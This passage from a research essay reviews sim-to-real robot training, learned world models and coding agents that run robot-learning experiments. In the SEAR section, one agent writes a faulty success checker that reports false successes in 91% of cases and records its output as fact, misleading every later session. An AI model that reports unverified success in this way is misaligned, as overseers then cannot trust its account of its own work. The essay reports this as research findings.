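Walking is the clearest success. Rudin and colleagues trained a walking policy in simulation, varying the ground's friction between 0.5 and 1.25, adding sensor noise based on measurements from the real robot, and pushing the simulated robots every ten seconds. The policy ran on the physical ANYmal robot without further training and climbed stairs. Its main weakness was the robot's map of the terrain, built from laser scans, which was much worse than the perfect map in the simulator, so the team limited the robot's speed to 0.6 metres per second.

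Four years later, Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025) trained walking policies for two commercial humanoids, the Unitree G1 and Booster T1, on a single gaming GPU (*Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*). Aljalbout and colleagues report that other groups have used simulation to train drones that beat human champions at racing.

These successes have features that most manual work lacks. A walking policy controls a body that its makers know well, and it can rely mainly on joint and balance sensors, so realistic images matter less. Drones touch nothing while they fly. Walking therefore shows what automated researchers could do quickly once a simulator is good enough, but it is weaker evidence of how soon simulators will be good enough for manual work.

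### Manipulation is catching up

*MolmoB0T* is the strongest evidence that a general manipulation policy doesn't need real data, contrary to what many roboticists thought until recently. A scripted planner with access to the exact position of everything in the simulated scene picked up and moved objects, and the team saved 1.7 million successful attempts as demonstrations. They randomised lighting, textures, friction and camera positions, and trained a VLA to imitate the planner from images, without using RL.

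They then tested the policy on a real arm in a kitchen, a workroom, a bedroom and an office. The task was to put everyday objects into containers such as bowls and boxes, and the policy succeeded in 79.2% of 120 attempts. Physical Intelligence's π0.5, which had trained on more than 10,000 hours of real data and then on recordings from the same type of robot, succeeded in 39.2%. To check whether the model's design explained the difference, the team trained a model with the older π0 design on only the simulated data. It succeeded in 46.5% of attempts, far more than the original π0, so the data was responsible for much of the gain.

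The team ran this test itself, and it covered only picking and placing, which made up most of the simulated data for that arm. π0.5 had trained for a much wider range of tasks. The same approach did worse on doors. A policy that opened 78% of doors in simulation opened a real one in 2 of 9 attempts, though hardware faults interrupted some of the attempts.

When the *MolmoB0T* team kept the number of demonstrations at 50,000 and varied the number of simulated homes, success barely changed. This conflicts with the Tsinghua team's results on real demonstrations, where variety mattered most. The *MolmoB0T* team suspects that pretraining on images already teaches a model to cope with different backgrounds. Each simulated home also had several rooms, so even the smallest set may have been varied enough.

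Simulation has also worked for tasks very similar to inserting the pin. *InsertAnything* (2026) used RL to train an insertion policy on a simulated hexagonal peg and then ran it on a real robot, with no real demonstrations. The policy succeeded in 95% of attempts across eight real insertion tasks it had not been trained on. Policies from the same project worked with a gap between peg and hole as small as 0.02 mm, about a quarter of the width of a human hair.

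*Play2Perfect* (2026) did less well at tight fits. A robot hand had to pick up a part, turn it the right way round and insert it. It succeeded in 10 of 10 attempts with a 10 mm gap, 9 of 10 with 2 mm, and 6 of 10 with 0.5 mm. Across all its real-world tests, 18 of 60 attempts failed, mostly during the final contact, when the fingers could block the camera's view. *InsertAnything* used force feedback, while *Play2Perfect* relied on cameras to track the part, which may explain some of the difference. The tasks also differed, so the results don't show which method is better.

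Some projects avoid having to simulate realistic images by simplifying the policy's input. *SimToolReal* (2026) gives its policy only a tool's position and angle and a rough box showing where to grip it, and the policy can use real tools it never trained on. *Mana* (2026) uses the three-dimensional outline from a depth camera, and its policies worked real tongs, pliers, syringes and clothespins after training only on simulated data. But these inputs leave out information that some jobs need, such as the colour of a wire or a stain on a shirt.

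Results vary widely between projects. *Efficient Sim-to-Real Transfer of World-Action Models from Synthetic Priors* (2026) reports an average success rate of only 35% on a real arm after training on about 800 simulated demonstrations per task. Policies trained on 10 or 50 real demonstrations did worse, though they also had a different design.

### Why contact and cloth are hard

At each step, a simulator has to calculate whether two touching surfaces stick, slip or separate. When a robot is fitting a pin into a hole, a tiny error can change the result and send the pin in a different direction. Real surfaces also deform under pressure, and their friction changes with speed. Calculating all of this would be too slow for training, so most simulators treat a contact as a few points with simple friction rules and simplify detailed shapes. These approximations are usually good enough for a foot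 on the ground, but their errors matter much more when two fingers hold a pin against the rim of a hole.

Making the simulator accurate only at the contacts that matter can help. *ConCent* (2026) used a single real demonstration to adjust the simulated shapes where the parts touch, then trained a policy in the corrected simulator. The policy fitted blocks into a shape-sorting toy in 16 of 20 real attempts, and it did worse without the adjustment. This is encouraging because the adjustment needed so little real data, but the team tested it on only one toy.

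Cloth is harder still, because every part of it can bend and touch every other part. *Benchmarking the Sim-to-Real Gap in Cloth Manipulation* (Blanco-Mulero, Barbany and colleagues, 2023) compared four popular simulators with recordings of real cloth, and *Real Garment Benchmark (RGBench)* (2025) extended the comparison from simple towels to clothes. The test replays a real robot's movements in the simulator and measures how far the simulated garment ends up from the real one.

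*FabricBench* (2026) describes a new simulator whose average error on this test was 39% lower than that of Nvidia's Isaac Sim and 58% lower than that of PyBullet, another common simulator. It was the most accurate in 13 of 14 combinations of garment and movement, and the exception involved a thick hoodie. Real gripper fingers stop when they close on a bunched-up stack of fabric, but the simulated hoodie was a single thin layer, so the simulated fingers closed too far. Randomising the friction or stiffness wouldn't have fixed this, because no setting gives a thin layer the bulk of a folded hoodie.

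### Who builds the scenes and writes the rewards

Chips can run a simulation thousands of times, but somebody has to build it first. Akkaya and colleagues modelled the Rubik's cube as 26 separate pieces with 66 degrees of freedom. Their first version jammed too easily, so they shaved about 1.4 mm off the edges of the pieces until the simulated cube behaved more like a real one.

Designing rewards takes similar work. Rudin and colleagues combined nine reward terms, including penalties for jerky movements and for bumping the legs. Their robots often learned to drag a leg or hold their bodies too high or too low, so the team adjusted the weight of each term until the policy was fit for the real robot. To use the same method on Cassie, a two-legged robot, they had to add a reward for standing on one foot. Language models can already draft rewards like these, which makes this one of the easier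 steps to automate.

*MolmoB0T* uses a planner instead of rewards, but the planner also takes preparation. The project drew on more than 200,000 ready-made indoor scenes, large libraries of objects, and precomputed grasps for each object, yet it covered only eight kinds of task. Writing a planner that can wire a socket or change a dressing correctly in simulation would be much harder, because these jobs don't follow a simple script the way picking up an object does.

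### What more researchers could fix

Much of this is ordinary software work, and automated researchers could plausibly speed it up greatly. They could write faster contact code, generate scenes and objects, draft and test rewards, and write planners for new tasks. Experiments would also be quick, since the whole *MolmoB0T* dataset would take about three days to produce on 100 GPUs, and a walking policy trains in minutes. The thin hoodie is a software problem too. A better model could give the fabric its real thickness, but would probably run more slowly.

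Simulators need physical measurements, such as how stiff a fabric is after fifty washes or how a gripper changes as it wears. Randomisation reduces the need for exact measurements, because the engineer only has to know a plausible range. *ConCent* suggests that a single demonstration may sometimes supply the remaining information. But randomisation only covers effects that somebody thought to include, and finding out what else goes wrong in kitchens and workshops requires data from those places. Robots and cameras could collect that data, and better researchers would choose more informative measurements, but taking them would still require time.

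Simulation would save an automated researcher the most robot time if it could replace testing on real robots. This depends on whether the policies that do best in simulation also do best on the robot. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) combined RL in simulation with real demonstrations and raised the success rate on a real peg-insertion task from 32.5% to 42.5%. During training, success on the real robot generally rose with success in simulation, though the two did not match perfectly.

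A policy that does well in simulation can do badly on a real robot. Akkaya and colleagues tested seven policies on a simpler task, turning a block to a requested position. They counted how many turns in a row each policy managed, up to 50, in simulation and on the real hand. The correlation between the two sets of scores is about 0.69, where 1 would be a perfect match. The policy trained with hand-picked randomisation came third in simulation, averaging 42.5 turns, but second to last on the real hand, averaging 2.7. The simulated test used the same hand-picked ranges, which gave that policy an unfair advantage, and ten real attempts per policy is a small sample.

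Even an imperfect simulator could reject most bad versions of a policy. Suppose automated researchers produced 1,000 versions of the pin policy a week. Giving each one the full 25 robot-hours of testing would take about 150 arms running day and night. If they tested only the 20 that did best in simulation, they would need 500 robot-hours, or three arms. For the block, the top three of the seven policies in simulation included the two that worked best on the real hand. The third managed 2.7 turns, and only testing on the real hand could reveal its weakness.

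## Can learned world models replace experience on real robots?

A physics simulator can only calculate what somebody has put into it, so every new garment, tool and room has to be modelled before a policy can practise with it. A learned world model avoids much of this work. It is a neural network trained on recordings to predict what a robot's sensors will pick up next. If these predictions were accurate enough, automated researchers could train and test a policy in any place they had a photograph of, and hours on real robots would matter much less.

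### How a world model differs from a simulator

An action-conditioned world model is a probability distribution over the next observation, given the observations so far and an action:

$$p_\phi(o_{t+1} \mid o_{1:t},\, a_t)$$

Here $o$ is an observation, $a$ is a command, and $\phi$ is the network's adjustable numbers, which training changes to make the recorded observations likely. Suppose the gripper is about to close on the pin but is 3 mm too far to one side. Given the camera images and the command "close", a good model would usually generate an image of the fingers knocking the pin over, and occasionally one of the pin dangling from a fingertip. To predict further ahead, software feeds the generated image and the next command back into the model, as if a camera had taken the image. Researchers call a chain of such predictions a rollout.

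Unlike a physics simulator, a world model has no list of objects and their positions, and no equations that engineers wrote. It can start from a single photograph, and it can handle cloth or liquid as far as its training videos show how they behave. But nothing prevents a pin in its generated images from changing length or disappearing. Because the model doesn't record where the pin is, a person or another AI model has to judge from the images whether an attempt succeeded.

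Developers use world models to generate training data, plan a robot's movements and score policies. Errors matter more in some of these uses than in others, so evidence that a world model works for one use doesn't necessarily mean it will work for another.

### Generating training data

*DreamGen* (Jang, Ye and colleagues at Nvidia, 2025) taught a humanoid robot skills that no operator had demonstrated on it. The team took a video generator pretrained on web video and fine-tuned it on 2,884 recordings of the robot picking things up and putting them down in one laboratory. Given a photograph of a scene and an instruction such as "water the flowers", the generator then produced a video of the robot doing the job. (It takes instructions in words instead of robot commands, so it is a looser kind of world model than the formula describes.) A second network, an inverse-dynamics model, estimated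 the movement that would lead from one video frame to another. These estimates turned each video into a demonstration, and the team trained a policy on the demonstrations by imitation.

With 50 generated videos for each of 14 new behaviours, the policy averaged 43.2% on the real robot. The same type of policy, fine-tuned only on the real pick-and-place recordings, averaged 11.2%. Both figures include partial credit, such as half a point for picking up the bottle in a pouring task. Results ranged from 95% for watering flowers to 10% for closing a lunchbox. On 13 tasks in places where the team had taken photographs but recorded no robot data, the average was 28.5%, against zero for the comparison policy.

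Generated videos also helped with tasks that had a few real demonstrations, usually 10 to 13 each. Average success rose from 37% to 46.4% on four humanoid tasks, from 23% to 37% on three tasks with a Franka arm, and from 21% to 45.5% on two tasks with a cheap arm. Several of these tasks, such as folding towels and wiping up liquid, are hard to simulate with physics equations.

The method took a lot of computing power. For one simulated benchmark, Jang and colleagues generated 240,000 videos in 54 hours on 1,500 GPUs, about 20 GPU-minutes per video. If each video lasted ten seconds, a GPU produced about 30 seconds of robot video an hour. That is roughly a hundredth of what each GPU produced in the physics simulator behind *MolmoB0T*. A policy trained only on such videos succeeded in 20.6% of attempts across the benchmark's 24 tasks.

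A policy can also practise by RL inside a world model, which generates the images that a simulator would otherwise provide. In *Ctrl-World* (2025), further training on generated data raised success on unfamiliar instructions from 38.7% to 83.4%. The team expected no such gain on instructions the policy already knew, because the model wasn't accurate enough to improve the movements themselves. The RL method in *Achieve What You Imagined* (2026) used feedback from a world model to raise average success on four real-robot tasks from 43.4% to 75.1%, 13.7 points above Physical Intelligence's π0.5. The policy's successful attempts also became faster on average, and the median attempt became faster on three of the four tasks. In *World-Gymnast* (2026), RL inside a video world model beat both ordinary fine-tuning and physics simulators, according to the survey *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026).

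### Planning with predicted outcomes

A robot can also use a world model while it works, by predicting what several possible movements would do and choosing the best one. In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues at Meta (2025) pretrained a network on more than a million hours of web video, then trained a smaller network on less than 62 hours of robot video from the DROID dataset to predict the effect of an arm's movements. Their model predicts a compressed numerical description of the next image rather than the image itself. The description leaves out unpredictable details, such as the position of every leaf on a tree.

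To plan, the software receives a picture of the goal and searches for the commands whose predicted outcome comes closest to it:

$$a^*_{1:T} = \arg\min_{a_{1:T}} \left\lVert P(a_{1:T};\, s_k, z_k) - z_g \right\rVert_1$$

$P$ is the world model's prediction after $T$ commands, $s_k$ is the arm's current position, and $z_k$ and $z_g$ are the descriptions of the current image and the goal image. The software tries 800 random commands, keeps the best, draws new ones close to them, and repeats this ten times. The robot carries out the best command, takes a new picture and plans again.

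Assran and colleagues tested this on arms in two laboratories that do not appear in DROID, with ten attempts per task in each. The robots picked up a cup and put it in the right place in 80% of attempts, and did the same with a box in 65%. The comparison policy, Octo, had learned from over a million robot recordings and then from all of DROID, but succeeded in 15% of attempts with the cup and 10% with the box. When the task was only to grasp the object, the planner succeeded in 65% of attempts with the cup and 25% with the box.

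People did part of the planning, however. For the pick-and-place tasks, the team supplied two intermediate pictures, one of the gripper holding the object and one of the object near its destination. They also tried several camera positions until they found one that worked. Each command took 16 seconds to plan, so planning the 18 commands in a pick-and-place attempt took almost five minutes. Planning with Cosmos, Nvidia's video generator, was much slower, at four minutes per command, and never completed the pick-and-place task.

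A newer design avoids the search. *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* (Ye, Ge et al., 2026) presents DreamZero, an Nvidia model that generates a short video of what should happen next together with the commands that would make it happen. Generating 1.6 seconds of movement originally took 5.7 seconds on a single GPU. The team cut this to 0.15 seconds, or about seven predictions a second, by changing the software, the hardware and the training method. Automated researchers would probably be good at this kind of engineering, since it needs very little robot time.

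Ye and colleagues trained DreamZero on about 500 hours of teleoperation that they had recorded in 22 places, including homes, shops and offices. They then tested it in new places with new objects, making 80 attempts at each set of ten tasks. On kinds of task in the training data, it completed 62.2% of the steps on average, compared with 27.4% for the best VLA. On tasks absent from the data, such as ironing and untying shoelaces, the figures were 39.5% and 16.3%. The VLAs had the advantage of earlier training on thousands of hours of robot data. These figures measure progress through a task, and complete successes were rarer. In a separate test on another robot, DreamZero averaged 49% progress on unfamiliar tasks and finished 22.5% of attempts.

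Most of DreamZero's failures happened because it generated the wrong video, which the robot then followed faithfully. *GreenWAM* (2026) tested a similar model in simulated scenes. When the scenes were randomised, the policy succeeded in 85% of the episodes with the most accurate predictions and 27% of those with the least accurate. Better video generators should therefore produce better robot policies of this type, at least for tasks that don't need great precision. Ye and colleagues say that DreamZero is still limited on tasks that need sub-centimetre accuracy, such as inserting a key.

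### Scoring policies without a robot

For an automated researcher, the most valuable use of a learned world model may be testing robot policies. The policy receives a generated image and outputs a command, the world model generates the next image, and this continues until the attempt ends. Repeating this process from many starting images gives a predicted success rate.

In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), Choromanski, Devin and colleagues at Google DeepMind used a version of the company's video generator Veo 2 that they had fine-tuned on a large set of robot recordings to predict how well robot policies would perform. They compared eight versions of a policy for a two-armed robot on five tasks, such as putting grapes into a lunch box, and checked the predictions with more than 1,600 attempts on real robots. The predictions ranked the policies accurately,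 but the predicted success rates were lower than the real ones.

They also used an image editor to add new objects, toys or coloured cloths to the starting photographs, and then recreated these scenes on real tables. The model correctly predicted that extra toys would hurt the policy's performance least and that an unfamiliar target object would hurt it most. The videos showed one reason, which was that the policy often reached for a familiar banana when told to pick up a pink brush. The same method can reveal dangers that nobody would want to test physically. In one generated scene, the gripper touched a person's hand when told to quickly grab a red block, and the real robot did the same when the team repeated the scene with props.

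Researchers usually measure agreement with the Pearson correlation between predicted and real success rates, which is 1 when the points lie exactly on a rising straight line. A second measure, mean maximum rank violation (MMRV), checks the ranking:

$$\text{MMRV} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{j}\ \lvert R_i - R_j\rvert \cdot \mathbb{1}\left[\text{the model ranks } i \text{ and } j \text{ in the wrong order}\right]$$

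$R_i$ is the real success rate of policy $i$. For each of the $n$ policies, the formula takes the largest gap in real success rate between that policy and any policy it is ranked in the wrong order with, then averages these gaps. The result is zero when every pair is in the right order.

Newer projects use different tests. In *ProWorld* (2026), the policy reacts to the generated images and to a prediction of the robot's joint positions, as it would on a real robot. In *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026), the world model gets the complete sequence of commands for each attempt, and GPT-5 judges the resulting video. The commands seem to come from attempts already made on real robots, so this test checks the model's predictions but doesn't yet save robot time. *ViTacWorld* (2026), *DexTouch-WM* (2026) and *Physical Canvas* (2026) add touch to the images.

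| Project | What the team compared | Pearson correlation | Other measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choromanski and colleagues | One policy in several kinds of altered scene | 0.86 | MMRV 0.06 |
| *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* | Six policies, 90 attempts each | 0.983 | MMRV 0.002 |
| *ProWorld* | Three policies on four tasks | 0.95 | Correlation of ranks 0.94 |
| *ViTacWorld* | Three versions of a policy on four tasks | 0.863 | Average error 12.3 percentage points |
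| *DexTouch-WM* | Several policies, averaged over tasks | 0.844 | MMRV 0.017 |
| *Physical Canvas* | Three policies, averaged over four tasks | 0.885 | Share of variation explained (R²) 0.791 |

These are high correlations, but they come from few policies, and the developers of each model ran the tests. A high correlation also says little about a choice between two good policies. Suppose a world model scores three versions of the pin policy:

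| Version | Real success | Predicted success |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 70% |
| B | 85% | 75% |
| C | 40% | 30% |

The correlation is 0.98 and the MMRV only 0.03, but a researcher who trusted the model would choose B over A, the better version. Improving a policy usually means choosing between versions about this close. *ViTacWorld* similarly claims only that its results can be used to compare versions, not to determine exact success rates.

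World models also tend to make tasks look too easy, as both models tested in *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) did. In *DreamTrue* (2026), the baseline models often generated a successful ending after the gripper had missed the object, especially for weak policies. According to a line fitted to their predictions, a policy that always failed would appear to succeed almost 9% of the time. The paper's own method cut the average error from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points, but the comparison was with a physics simulator, not real robots. In *WorldFailBench* (2026), seven world models showed substantial gaps in reproducing how policies fail and which scene changes cause the failures. Researchers need to know both to decide what to fix.

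Physics simulators can also score policies. *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* found a strong correlation between simulated and real performance over more than 1,500 paired attempts. The main advantage of a world model is that nobody has to build the scene, which can take months of expert work if the simulated images must look real.

### Drift, exploits and missing touch

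Small errors add up in a long rollout. Suppose each second of generated video moves the pin 0.1 mm too far to the right, and the hole leaves a 0.5 mm gap on each side. After eight seconds the generated pin is 0.8 mm from where the real one would be, so it may slide into the hole on screen when the real pin would hit the rim. The policy makes this worse because it reacts to the generated images, and a wrong image leads to a command it would not have given on the real bench.

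Choromanski and colleagues limited their rollouts to eight seconds and describe consistent generation over a minute or more as an unsolved problem. Sunday's laundry robot takes a median of 2 minutes 13 seconds per garment, so a rollout covering one garment would need to be about 17 times as long as theirs. DreamZero avoids drift by replacing its generated frames with real camera images after each short burst of movement. This works well on a robot that is already running, but a team scoring or training a policy without a robot has no real images to substitute.

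RL exploits a world model's mistakes just as it does a physics simulator's. Suppose a firm grip on the pin succeeds 80% of the time both in reality and in the model. A grip on the pin's tip succeeds 10% of the time in reality but 95% of the time in the model, because the model's training data contains few such grips. RL will teach the policy to hold the pin by its tip. Searching over more policies makes this more likely. If 1% of 1,000 policies use the tip grip, those ten will probably have the highest predicted scores.

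Policies trained in learned world models have exploited the models' errors in practice. In *Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL* (2026), a humanoid had to grasp and lift a box. Its policy learned that, inside the world model, moving the hand into a lifting pose made the box jump into its grasp. The team ran this policy on the real robot and used recordings of what happened to correct the model, which it had first trained on 16.5 hours of unstructured robot data. In some of the comparison runs in *PlayWorld* (2026), the predicted results improved while real success fell. *PlayWorld* recommends checking policies on a real robot during training and stopping early.

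Theory also gives a reason to expect this. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls a model exploitable if it ranks one policy above another that does better in the real world. The paper proves that this is essentially unavoidable when the set of possible policies is large. Under a looser definition, it derives a rollout length within which developers can avoid the problem. The result doesn't show that the mistakes must be large, and there are practical remedies, such as *HaWMPO* (2026), which reduces the reward for parts of a rollout that look unrealistic.

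Video also lacks information about force. A pin resting lightly in a hole may look almost the same from above as one jammed in at an angle, but a wrist sensor would register very different forces. Adding touch recordings helps. In *DexTouch-WM*, a model trained on touch data from both people and robots agreed better with real tests than one trained on robot data alone (average correlation 0.844 versus 0.646). This suggests that people wearing touch sensors could supply some of the missing data without using a robot. But web video contains no touch recordings, so somebody would have to collect them.

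### How much robot time world models save

Web video seems to teach a model what ironing, pouring and opening a microwave look like, which is why *DreamGen* could produce usable demonstrations of them. But it doesn't teach the model how a particular robot moves. Before any fine-tuning, none of the robot videos made by the video generator Wan 2.1 followed the instruction, according to ratings by GPT-4o. After fine-tuning on 100 recordings of the humanoid, 72% of its videos with unfamiliar objects did. Jang and colleagues could not eliminate the need for robot data, and say that how to do so remains an open question.

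These projects used little robot data. Meta's planner needed 62 hours and DreamZero 500, whereas Physical Intelligence had over 10,000 hours for π0. DreamZero was then adapted to a different two-armed robot with 30 minutes of recordings. Showing the original model 12 minutes of video of people doing nine unfamiliar tasks raised its average progress on those tasks from 38.3% to 54.3%, and 20 minutes of video of another robot had about the same effect. Each of these averages has a standard error of eight to ten percentage points, so the true gains could be a good deal smaller.

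Robots are harder to replace as a source of data on failures and contact. Operators usually record successful demonstrations, so world models are trained on few missed grasps, which probably explains why some predict success when a grasp misses. Each improvement also leads the policy into new situations, and the survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) reports that a fixed world model fails most often there. One remedy it describes is to run the updated policy and add the results to the model's training data. If that becomes standard, robot time would depend mainly on how many rounds of improvement a task needs, and far less on how long the policy practises in each round.

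Aschenbrenner's argument works best if more computing power and better algorithms can make up for scarce robot data, and some results support this. *RoboJEPA* (2026) trained world models with between 22 million and 8 billion parameters and found that their quality improved predictably with computing power. Success on a real robot also tended to rise with model size. Ye and colleagues trained two sizes of DreamZero on the same data. The version with 14 billion parameters achieved 50% progress on simple tasks, while the version with 5 billion achieved 21%. VLAs of both sizes scored zero, so the type of model mattered too. Ye and colleagues don't claim to have found a scaling law.

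The amount of data available also limits world models. *RoboJEPA* notes that scaling curves can show when a model has learned all it can from a fixed amount of data, after which more computing power helps little. In *UniWAM* (2026), which used between 250 and 5,000 hours of robot data, adding an equal amount of human video helped only once there were about 1,000 hours of robot data. That is a modest requirement, since 100 robots could record that much in ten hours, but human video was not a substitute for robot data at the start.

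Gains from human video are also slow. In one set-up in *Open-HumanWAM*, success under familiar conditions rose from 71.2% with 100 hours of human video to 80.0% with 10,000, or 4.4 percentage points for every tenfold increase. At that rate, reaching 99% would take about 200 million hours, although the rate is unlikely to hold that far. In another set-up, success under familiar conditions stayed between 87.4% and 89.0% from 100 to 50,000 hours, and the extra video helped only under unfamiliar conditions. More video may therefore improve versatility much more than reliability.

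World models could make automated researchers much less dependent on robots at the many-tasks level, where policies mostly fail because a place or an object is new. They are much less useful for proving that a policy is reliable. With average errors of 7 to 12 percentage points, researchers can use a world model to reject a pin policy that works half the time, but not to distinguish a 99% success rate from 99.9%. Making world models accurate enough for that would probably take many more recordings of real contact, including touch and failed attempts, and real robots would have to make most of the failed attempts.

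## What have AI agents achieved so far as robot-learning researchers?

Simulators and learned world models reduce the time needed on real robots, but researchers still have to decide what to train in them, work out why a policy failed and choose what to try next. Aschenbrenner expects AI systems to take over this work. Several teams have now given parts of it to coding agents, which are language models that write and run programs, read the results and work for hours without help. Nobody claims that these agents are superhuman researchers, but their results are the most direct evidence of what automated researchers can do for robots and where they get stuck.

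### From writing rewards to running experiments

Language models first contributed to robot learning by writing reward functions. In Eureka (2023), a language model wrote the reward as a short program, RL trained a policy on it in simulation, and the model then read the training statistics and rewrote the reward. *Agent-Driven Autonomous Reinforcement Learning Research* (Khandelwal and Gupta, 2026) reports that Eureka's rewards matched or beat human-designed ones on walking and hand-manipulation tasks. In DrEureka (2024), the model also chose how widely to randomise the simulator's settings. *ENPIRE* (Xiao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) points out that both systems did all their revision in simulation and used a real robot only afterwards, if at all, so failures on a physical robot could not influence the next reward.

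In March 2026 Khandelwal and Gupta reported on a project in which an agent based on Anthropic's Claude ran most of the research loop. The aim was to train a policy to walk a four-legged robot over rough ground in simulation. They gave the agent brief instructions, such as to tune two training methods or consult published code. The agent edited the rewards and the terrain, started jobs on four GPUs, stopped the ones that hung and chose the next batch. It ran more than 70 experiments in 14 rounds.

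The agent's most useful work was finding out why the simulator kept freezing. Simulating fewer robots and changing memory settings didn't help, and it then traced the problem to terrain with boxes and stair-like steps. On smoother slopes, long runs began to finish, although some still hung. The agent also copied four reward terms from a published project, but set the penalties so high that the robots fell over at once, and then lowered them. Its best policy stayed upright for the whole episode 97% of the time and missed the requested speed by 0.263 on average (presumably in metres per second).

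The average reward rose about 16-fold, but it is a poor measure of progress because the agent kept changing the reward. The speed error is a better measure, and it fell only from 0.29 in the eighth round to 0.263 in the twelfth. Two more rounds didn't improve it. Removing the stairs had also made the task easier, whereas Rudin and colleagues' policy climbed real stairs in 2021. So the agent did competent engineering on a problem that people had already solved, and Khandelwal and Gupta stress that a person set the agenda.

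### ENPIRE's experiments on real robots

ENPIRE, which a team from Nvidia, Carnegie Mellon and Berkeley presented in June 2026, put physical robots inside the loop. Its fleet has eight identical stations, each with two arms, cameras, a computer with one GPU, and its own coding agent. The agents worked on four tasks:

- pushing a T-shaped block onto a target without grasping it (a standard test called Push-T)
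- putting pins into 4 mm holes
- seating a graphics card in a motherboard
- cutting the tail off a zip tie with scissors

People helped at the start. For each task, an agent built an environment that limits the robot's movements to a safe range, checks whether an attempt succeeded, and resets the scene. A person assessed the results. For the success check, a person also recorded a few minutes of successes and failures and specified how accurate and fast the check had to be. The agent's check for the pin combines the camera view, the height of the gripper and an estimate of the force. The check for the zip tie needs two camera views, because one alone can mislead.

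The reset programs can find, grasp and reposition objects, and they leave the robot at the start of the hardest step. In the pin task, the gripper starts each attempt already holding the pin above the hole. The robot therefore spends its practice time on the insertion, but the policy's success rate probably covers only that step.

The agents then worked alone, with instructions to reach 100% success over 50 attempts in a row. They could read papers online, run commands without asking permission, and change any of the training code. They tried behaviour cloning, several kinds of RL, and combinations of the two. When several stations worked on one task, each agent tested its own ideas and shared its code, and the others copied whatever worked.

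In one pin-insertion run, the agents numbered their ideas up to at least 76, but a few produced most of the gain. Adding a term that keeps the RL policy close to the demonstrations raised success by 10.8 percentage points. Compensating for errors in the arm's controller added 1.3 points, and changing the batch size added 0.9. These are all familiar techniques, so the agents' contribution was to find a combination that worked on this robot. With one robot, it took more than an hour and a half to reach near-perfect success. With eight, it took about 40 minutes, well short of an eightfold speed-up.

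Xiao and colleagues report a 99% success rate on Push-T, pin insertion and zip-tie cutting. This sounds close to what a factory would want, but the robot had eight tries at each attempt. If every try succeeded independently with probability $p$, then

$$1-(1-p)^8 = 0.99 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1-0.01^{1/8} \approx 0.44$$

so a robot that gets the pin in only 44% of the time would score 99%. Xiao and colleagues say that their retries are not independent, because each one follows a failure that the policy has seen, and they argue that recovering from mistakes is part of being reliable. The 44% is therefore an illustration, not an estimate. If seeing a miss helps the next try, the first try may have succeeded less often than that. If some starting positions are much harder than others, the average try must have succeeded more often. Retrying is fine when a missed pin stays in the gripper,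 but it's no use to a robot that has dropped a glass.

Research on the Push-T task was much harder for agents on a physical robot than in simulation. Xiao and colleagues tested OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5, Claude Code with Opus 4.7, and Kimi Code with Kimi K2.6. All three wrote programs that solved the task in simulation. Codex and Claude Code reached 95% in about two hours, and Kimi Code took twice as long. On the real robot, two of the three failed. The researchers blame physics that is harder to predict than a simulator's. Friction, the robot's dynamics and how objects move all vary between attempts and between machines, so the same program can succeed once and fail the next time, and an agent can't easily tell whether a change helped. The researchers then encouraged the agents to combine written rules with trained policies and to test ideas on several robots.

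Some lessons carried over between tasks. After the pin experiments, the agents wrote a summary of what had worked, and agents starting on the graphics card used it to reach a high success rate. In a simulated kitchen, an agent found that a VLA did better if an ordinary program first moved the gripper to a point above the object. The same method worked on the real scissors.

ENPIRE is good evidence that agents can do robot-learning research on a bench that people have prepared. Xiao and colleagues say the preparation is only needed once, which is true for each task, but a thousand tasks would need a thousand reset procedures and success checks. They don't report how many hours of human work each environment took, and they thank five people for operating the fleet.

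### Learning, or only trying more often?

An agent's success rate can rise while it works even if it has learned nothing. If an agent has a 30% chance of writing a working pin program in each independent session, the chance that at least one program works after three sessions is about 66%. *SEAR* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the company Luma AI, presents a benchmark designed to separate learning from this kind of luck. The researchers tested seven language models on 330 simulated and five physical tasks, and the agents ran for more than four years in total.

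The agents worked in three ways. In code-as-policy, the agent writes an ordinary program that then controls the robot without the agent. In agent-as-policy, the agent chooses each command live. In auto-research, the agent collects data and fine-tunes a vision-language-action model (VLA). This is the closest of the three to what a robot-learning researcher does. An agent can keep a library of code and notes from one task to the next.

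Wang and colleagues controlled for several ways an agent could look better than it is. They measured the effect of repetition by comparing one long session with the best of three sessions a third as long, and the effect of the library by running the same agents without one. A separate program graded the finished policies on starting positions the agents had never seen, and the team repeated most simulated experiments three times.

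Repetition explained some of the improvement. On RoboLab, the hardest group of simulated tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 46.9% of attempts after one two-hour session and 48.5% with the best of three 40-minute sessions, so the longer session didn't help it. The Chinese model Kimi K3 scored 30.1% after the long session but only 6.4% with the best of the short ones, because it typically needed 88 minutes to get its first success, compared with 21 for Sol.

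The library also improved scores by 8 to 10 percentage points more than a simple rerun did. It raised Kimi's score on RoboLab to 51.9%. Sol did slightly worse with its own library (42.4%) and much better with one that Claude Opus 5 had written (60.6%), which shows that agents can pass on useful experience as code. They can also pass on mistakes. One Opus agent wrote a program to check whether objects were in the right place, and it wrongly reported success in 91% of 699 later cases. The agent recorded the program's result as fact, and every later session relied on it. That run scored 4.6%, while two otherwise identical runs scored 15.5% and 23.6%.

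### Agents that train a VLA

For auto-research, Claude Opus 5 had to improve Physical Intelligence's VLA, π0.5. The agent ran its programs from earlier sessions in simulation, saved recordings of their attempts, fine-tuned π0.5 on these, tested it and decided what to do next. It had the same total development time as the agents writing programs, for example 10 hours for each set of LIBERO tasks.

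| Simulated tasks | Number of tasks | Success of the agent's programs | Success of the VLA it trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| robosuite (basic arm tasks) | 7 | 97.1% | 61.0% |
| LIBERO (household tasks) | 40 | 94.4% | 94.0% |
| LIBERO-PRO (altered versions of LIBERO) | 160 | 91.8% | 90.6% |
| RoboLab (cluttered scenes) | 105 | 68.0% | 47.2% |

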